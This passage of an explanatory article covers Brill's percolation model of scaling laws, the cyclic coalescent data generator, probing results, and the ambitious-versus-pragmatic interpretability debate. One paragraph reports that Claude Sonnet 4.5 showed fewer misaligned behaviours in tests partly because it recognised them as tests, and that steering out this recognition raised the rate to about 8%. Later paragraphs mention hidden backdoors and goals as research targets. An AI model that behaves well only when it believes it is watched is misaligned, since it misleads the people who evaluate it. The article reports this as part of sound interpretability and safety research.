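The assumption of random input structure clearly fails for some data. In a table of carefully chosen measurements, each column means something, and in symbolic arithmetic the format reflects the mathematics. Language is a mixed case, because some words sound like what they mean and a model can exploit surface patterns without representing anything deeper. Brill replies that the theory should apply to the extent that a dataset's structure comes from the outside world rather than from its format. This is reasonable, but it does not help much in practice without a way to measure how much of the structure comes from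 each.

Brill also acknowledges that all-or-nothing bonds are a simplification. Many real concepts have typical and less typical members, and bonds of varying strength might describe these concepts better. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) use percolation to generate artificial datasets. They say the model lacks many features of real data, including relationships between wholes and their parts.

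The theory includes no mechanism that moves $p$ towards $p_c$, so Brill explains why real data should be near the threshold by arguing that people select tasks that can be learned. Far below the threshold, data look random and a network can do little except memorise them, while far above it a task's answer depends on too many variables at once. Learning is both useful and efficient only near the threshold.

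That explains why very high or very low values of $p$ would be rare, but not why $p$ should be close enough to the threshold for the critical exponents to apply. For language, Brill cites work by Youn and colleagues (2016), who found almost disconnected clusters of related concepts across many languages. This fits a value below the threshold, but it isn't a measurement of $p$. Brill left the search for percolation clusters in natural data to future work. In the 2026 paper, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson set $p = p_c$.

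Neural scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained Transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data did not follow a power law. A scaling law alone therefore does not show that the data have power-law clusters. The result does not rule out Brill's account, which also allows scaling through function approximation.

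### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead calculate the data exponent from two quantities measured in the text itself. The first is the uncertainty that remains about the next token (a word or part of a word) given the previous $n$ tokens. The avoidable part of this uncertainty shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart, which falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

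In a dataset of $M$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $M^{-1/2}$. A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than the noise, so the longest useful context is

$$n^* \propto M^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

More data lets the model use a longer context. If it quickly learns to make good use of everything within that context, the avoidable loss falls as

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto M^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

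For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, they measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, giving 0.141. They then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. When they used $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to rescale the curves for different context lengths, the curves almost overlapped, as the theory requires.

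This test is much stronger than any yet made of Brill's theory, because it uses real text and trained neural networks and checks a different prediction for each dataset. But the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current language models have far longer contexts and much more data. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to use trained models to estimate $\gamma$, because counting every possible sequence of tokens is impractical, so their estimate is not fully independent of neural networks.

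Brill's limit of 0.5 is compatible with both results but doesn't explain why they are so much lower or why they differ. Function approximation could produce exponents this small if the data had a dimension of about 22 for TinyStories and 28 for Wikipedia, but language would then be above the percolation threshold, and Brill expects it to be below. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the total loss without subtracting an irreducible part, which tends to make an exponent look smaller. The two theories also rely on different properties of language. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues requires only correlations between tokens, which are part of the surface structure that Brill sets aside by assuming general-purpose learning.

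## What has Brill worked on at Principles of Intelligence?

At Principles of Intelligence, Brill has used the percolation model to study what networks represent. The scaling theory models a network as capacity to be divided among clusters, but doesn't explain what the network computes with that capacity. Brill took up that question in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, shortly before joining the organisation.

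### From error to features

In that paper, Brill treats features as a coordinate system for the data. If the data form percolation clusters, a network needs to represent which cluster an input belongs to and where in the cluster it lies. In Brill's terms, context features identify the cluster and component features give the input's position within it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) had found single neurons in language models that respond to French text, to code in the programming language Go or to US patent documents. These neurons are likely context features. A large cluster contains smaller clusters with the same statistical shape, so Brill expects context features to range from broad to narrow. Component features work in groups. Brill also allows for surface features, which reflect the input's format more than the world it describes, such as the superficial patterns in images that can fool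 a classifier.

Brill uses this scheme to explain a problem with sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a larger autoencoder, a broad feature often breaks up into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. If the true features were a flat list, it would find additional features instead. Brill suggests that the larger autoencoder is picking out subclusters that the smaller one had lumped together.

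The theory also predicts when sparse autoencoders should work. At or below the percolation threshold, each input belongs to one of many clusters, so most features are inactive for any given input. Far above the threshold, representing one huge cluster requires many component features that are all active together, so sparse autoencoders should do badly.

Another prediction is that component features should need four dimensions, because the clusters have dimension 4. But the best-known multidimensional features need only two. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months in circles, and Brill acknowledges the contrast. The paper has no experiments. Its account of feature splitting fits results that were already known, but any theory with nested concepts would fit them too.

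Brill also extended the cluster picture in "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence" (2025), a paper for ILIAD 2. Brill proposes that data made of many sparse, low-dimensional clusters, a few large and most small, can serve as a model for how general intelligence scales. This proposal belongs with theories such as the quanta model.

Brill is also the third-listed author of "Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability" (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026). Scale-aware interpretability is based on the idea that some details of a network matter at one level of description but not at another, so interpretability tools should work at the level that matters. The approach connects to Brill's own research on the structure of data. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson call a better understanding of that structure a key element of the approach.

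### Data with known latent variables

When a sparse autoencoder finds a feature in a language model that seems to represent French text, researchers have no complete list of the model's real features to check it against. The model may not use that feature, and the autoencoder may have missed others. With artificial data, researchers know all the latent variables, the hidden quantities that helped generate the data, and can compare the autoencoder's output with them.

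Brill generates data and lets a network form its own activations, whereas several existing artificial tests imitate activations directly, copying properties that researchers have observed in real ones. In *Progress update: synthetic models of natural data*, a forum post that preceded the 2026 paper, Brill lists four properties that such data should share with natural data. The relevant latent variables should be sparse and hierarchical, the data should have a low intrinsic dimension, and category sizes should follow a power law.

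The post describes an early program that worked from coarse to fine. At each step it either started a new cluster, with probability 1/3, or replaced a random existing point with two linked points. The old point became a latent variable shared by its two replacements. Adding data therefore meant describing the same dataset in more detail. The program only approximated the shapes of real percolation clusters. The 2026 paper replaced it with an exact method that works from fine to coarse, by merging.

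Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson start with separate points, each with its own latent variable, and add the bonds between neighbouring points one at a time in random order. High-dimensional clusters have no loops, so every bond joins two separate clusters. Each time, they create a new latent variable that applies to every point in the merged cluster and place it above the top variables of the two old clusters. In the end, each cluster has a binary tree of latent variables, in which the root variable covers the whole cluster and each leaf variable covers a single point.

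The target, the number that the network has to predict for a point $x$, depends on all the latent variables between the root and that point. Each latent variable $z_i$ gets a random value from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is

$$y_x = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d_x}} \sum_{i=0}^{d_x} z_i,$$

where $d_x$ is the number of steps from the root down to the point. Dividing by the square root gives every target the same variance, however deep the point lies.

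### The cyclic coalescent on four points

A lattice with 100 dimensions has far too many sites to simulate directly. Fortunately, a critical cluster of $n$ points in high dimensions has the same distribution as a uniform random tree, in which every way of linking $n$ labelled points without loops is equally likely. Pitman (1999) had shown how to build such a tree by merging smaller ones, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to its combined size. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson's algorithm, the cyclic coalescent, does this with very little bookkeeping:

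1. Arrange the points in a random circle, each in a block of its own.
2. Draw one point at random from all the points. Large blocks contain more points, so this also favours large blocks.
3. Draw a second point at random from the next block around the circle.
4. Link the two points, merge their blocks and put a new latent variable above them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until one block is left.

Suppose there are four points and the random circle runs A, C, B, D and back to A. One possible run is:

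| Round | First point | Next block | Second point | Merged block | New latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | {B} | B | {B, C} | $z_1$ |
| 2 | B | {D} | D | {B, C, D} | $z_2$ |
| 3 | A | {B, C, D} | C | {A, B, C, D} | $z_3$ |

The links form a chain, A–C–B–D. In the tree of latent variables, $z_3$ is the root and covers all four points, $z_2$ covers B, C and D, and $z_1$ covers B and C. Including each point's own latent variable, the targets are

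$$y_A = \frac{z_3+z_A}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y_D = \frac{z_3+z_2+z_D}{\sqrt3},$$

$$y_B = \frac{z_3+z_2+z_1+z_B}{2}, \qquad y_C = \frac{z_3+z_2+z_1+z_C}{2}.$$

Let $z_3 = 0.5$, $z_2 = 1.0$ and $z_1 = 0.8$, and let the points' own values be −1.2 for A, 0.3 for B, −0.1 for C and 0.2 for D. The targets are then about −0.49 for A, 1.30 for B, 1.10 for C and 0.98 for D. B and C share three of their four terms, and their targets are close. A and C are also direct neighbours, but their link came last, so they share only $z_3$ and their targets are far apart.

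The circle gives the right probabilities because its order is random. With $k$ blocks left, any given block has a chance of $1/(k-1)$ of coming straight after any other. The first draw lands in block $i$, which has $n_i$ of the $n$ points, with probability $n_i/n$. Blocks $i$ and $j$ can merge in either order, so the probability that they do is

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\cdot\frac{n_i}{n} + \frac{1}{k-1}\cdot\frac{n_j}{n} = \frac{n_i+n_j}{n(k-1)},$$

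which is Pitman's rule. After the first round above, for example, {B, C} has a 3/8 chance of merging with A and a 3/8 chance of merging with D, while A and D have a 2/8 chance of merging with each other.

The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points, so the algorithm can produce very large datasets. As a check, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson generated 500,000 trees of six points and found them spread evenly over all 1,296 possible trees.

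### What the networks learned

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson made two datasets in a 100-dimensional space, one from a single cluster of 200,000 points and the other from 2 million points in clusters of many sizes. The cluster sizes in the second dataset follow the distribution for a complete lattice. Brill's scaling exponents are based on a $k^{-2}$ ranking instead, so a scaling experiment on this data would need new predictions.

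They then dropped every cluster with fewer than 500 points so that each remaining cluster had enough examples for training. According to their formula for cluster sizes, this leaves about 6% of the points, in roughly 80 clusters.

On each dataset they trained a small network of three blocks, similar to the feed-forward parts of a Transformer. They compared it with ridge regression, which can only fit a linear relation, and with nearest-neighbour regression. The scores are $R^2$, the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for:

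| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The low scores for ridge regression confirm that the task is nonlinear. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson used the nearest-neighbour score to estimate the best achievable result, and the networks roughly matched it. But the researchers trained the networks on 80% of the points. If they split the data at random, about 91% of the held-out points had a direct neighbour in the training set. In an earlier post, Brill had advised training on only a tiny subset of a generated dataset, because real training data are a tiny sample of all possible inputs. The high scores therefore show that the networks can fill small gaps, which is easier than generalising from sparse data.

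The main experiment tested whether the networks had learned the latent variables. Training used only the final targets, not the values of these variables. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson used linear probes, which are linear models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. They trained separate probes for every fifth level of the tree, down to level 200. At level 5 a single cluster can have up to 32 latent variables, so the probe has to output different values for points on different branches.

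The probes recovered the latent variables more accurately from the activations than from the raw input. The advantage was smaller for latent variables with more influence on the overall error, which cover a large part of their cluster. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suggest that these broad branches are already visible in the positions of the points, so the network has less to compute. The probes' error fell roughly as a power law with the measure of a latent variable's influence, but showed no such pattern with its depth in the tree.

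The probes' error was nearly the same in all three blocks, both for individual latent variables and for the running total from the root down. They gave no sign of the pattern one might expect, in which the network computes the broad branches in its first block and the finer ones later, adding up the target as it goes.

These results are correlational. A probe can find information that a network does not use, and only changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output could show whether the network uses it. The activations also contain at least 256 numbers, compared with 100 in the input, so a probe has more values to predict from. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson report no comparison with an untrained network of the same size, so some of the advantage may not come from learning.

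The model also does not yet cover text or classification, because each input is a list of numbers and each target is a single number. Its hierarchy consists of categories within categories (a dog is a kind of animal), not parts within wholes (a dog has a tail). Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suggest that clusters above the percolation threshold, which can contain loops, might provide a way to model overlapping concepts of that sort.

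### Plans for a benchmark

Brill's team at PIRAMID plans to follow the probes with causal tests. It also plans to run sparse autoencoders on networks trained on percolation data and compare the features they find with the known latent variables. This would test both the autoencoders and the theory. If the autoencoders show feature splitting on this data, as they do on language models, that would support Brill's claim that hierarchy in the data causes the splitting.

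The team wants larger datasets with more points for each latent variable, and experiments that vary the networks' width, depth and starting values. By mid-2027 it aims to produce a public benchmark that scores interpretability tools on how well they recover what a network has learned. The team needs a way to measure how much of the tree of latent variables a network has reconstructed, so that the benchmark doesn't penalize tools for missing something the network never learned.

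The team also plans to test whether the data are realistic. It would train networks on percolation data first to see whether this helps them learn natural data. It would also look for hierarchy in natural data, for instance by grouping the features that sparse autoencoders find in existing models. In addition, the team plans to change the latent variables while keeping the clusters fixed, and vice versa, to study when different networks learn to represent data in similar ways. This could provide some evidence on Brill's forum argument about whether an AI would share people's concepts.

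The code for generating the data and running the 2026 experiments is public. At the end of July 2026, the newest items on Brill's forum profile were the two posts introducing PIRAMID and its plans, and the benchmark had not yet been released.

### Ambitious or pragmatic interpretability?

PIRAMID describes its goal as ambitious interpretability, which in its fullest form means completely reverse-engineering an AI system. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to share that goal, but in late 2025 it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had moved to problems with more immediate value for safety. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests run on today's models as stand-ins for a larger goal.

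The team's main example of what went wrong is its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tests. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers the method useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but no longer thinks the results justify so much of the field's effort.

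The team contrasts this with an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model from Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) emphasised in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

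The DeepMind team distrusts toy settings like Brill's datasets. It warns that they are so far from advanced AI that researchers may study quirks that do not carry over, and it holds such projects to a higher standard. It also recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a few weeks unless there are signs of progress, whereas Brill has been developing the percolation model since 2024.

One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but thinks too many are already drawn to it.

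PIRAMID's case for theory is that future systems may differ from today's in their design, their memory or how they continue to learn. A tool tuned to current models may then fail without warning, while one based on general principles of learning has a better chance of working. The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon, and doubts that anyone can predict which basic findings will transfer.

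The two positions are closer on partial understanding. PIRAMID does not regard complete reverse-engineering as necessary or sufficient for alignment. It accepts partial explanations that help to make AI systems safer, provided they describe the mechanism a network really uses, not just something that correlates with its behaviour. It also plans to test its tools on practical problems such as finding hidden backdoors. The DeepMind team says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked. It also counts some tests of understanding as good proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

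Recovering the latent variables in percolation data is an objective test of that kind, and it would have given the DeepMind team a more meaningful measure than reconstruction error. But it is a good proxy only if tools that do well on percolation data also do well on language models, and so far nobody has shown that they do. Brill's team could check this by ranking several tools on its benchmark and seeing whether they rank in the same order at finding hidden goals or backdoors in real models.
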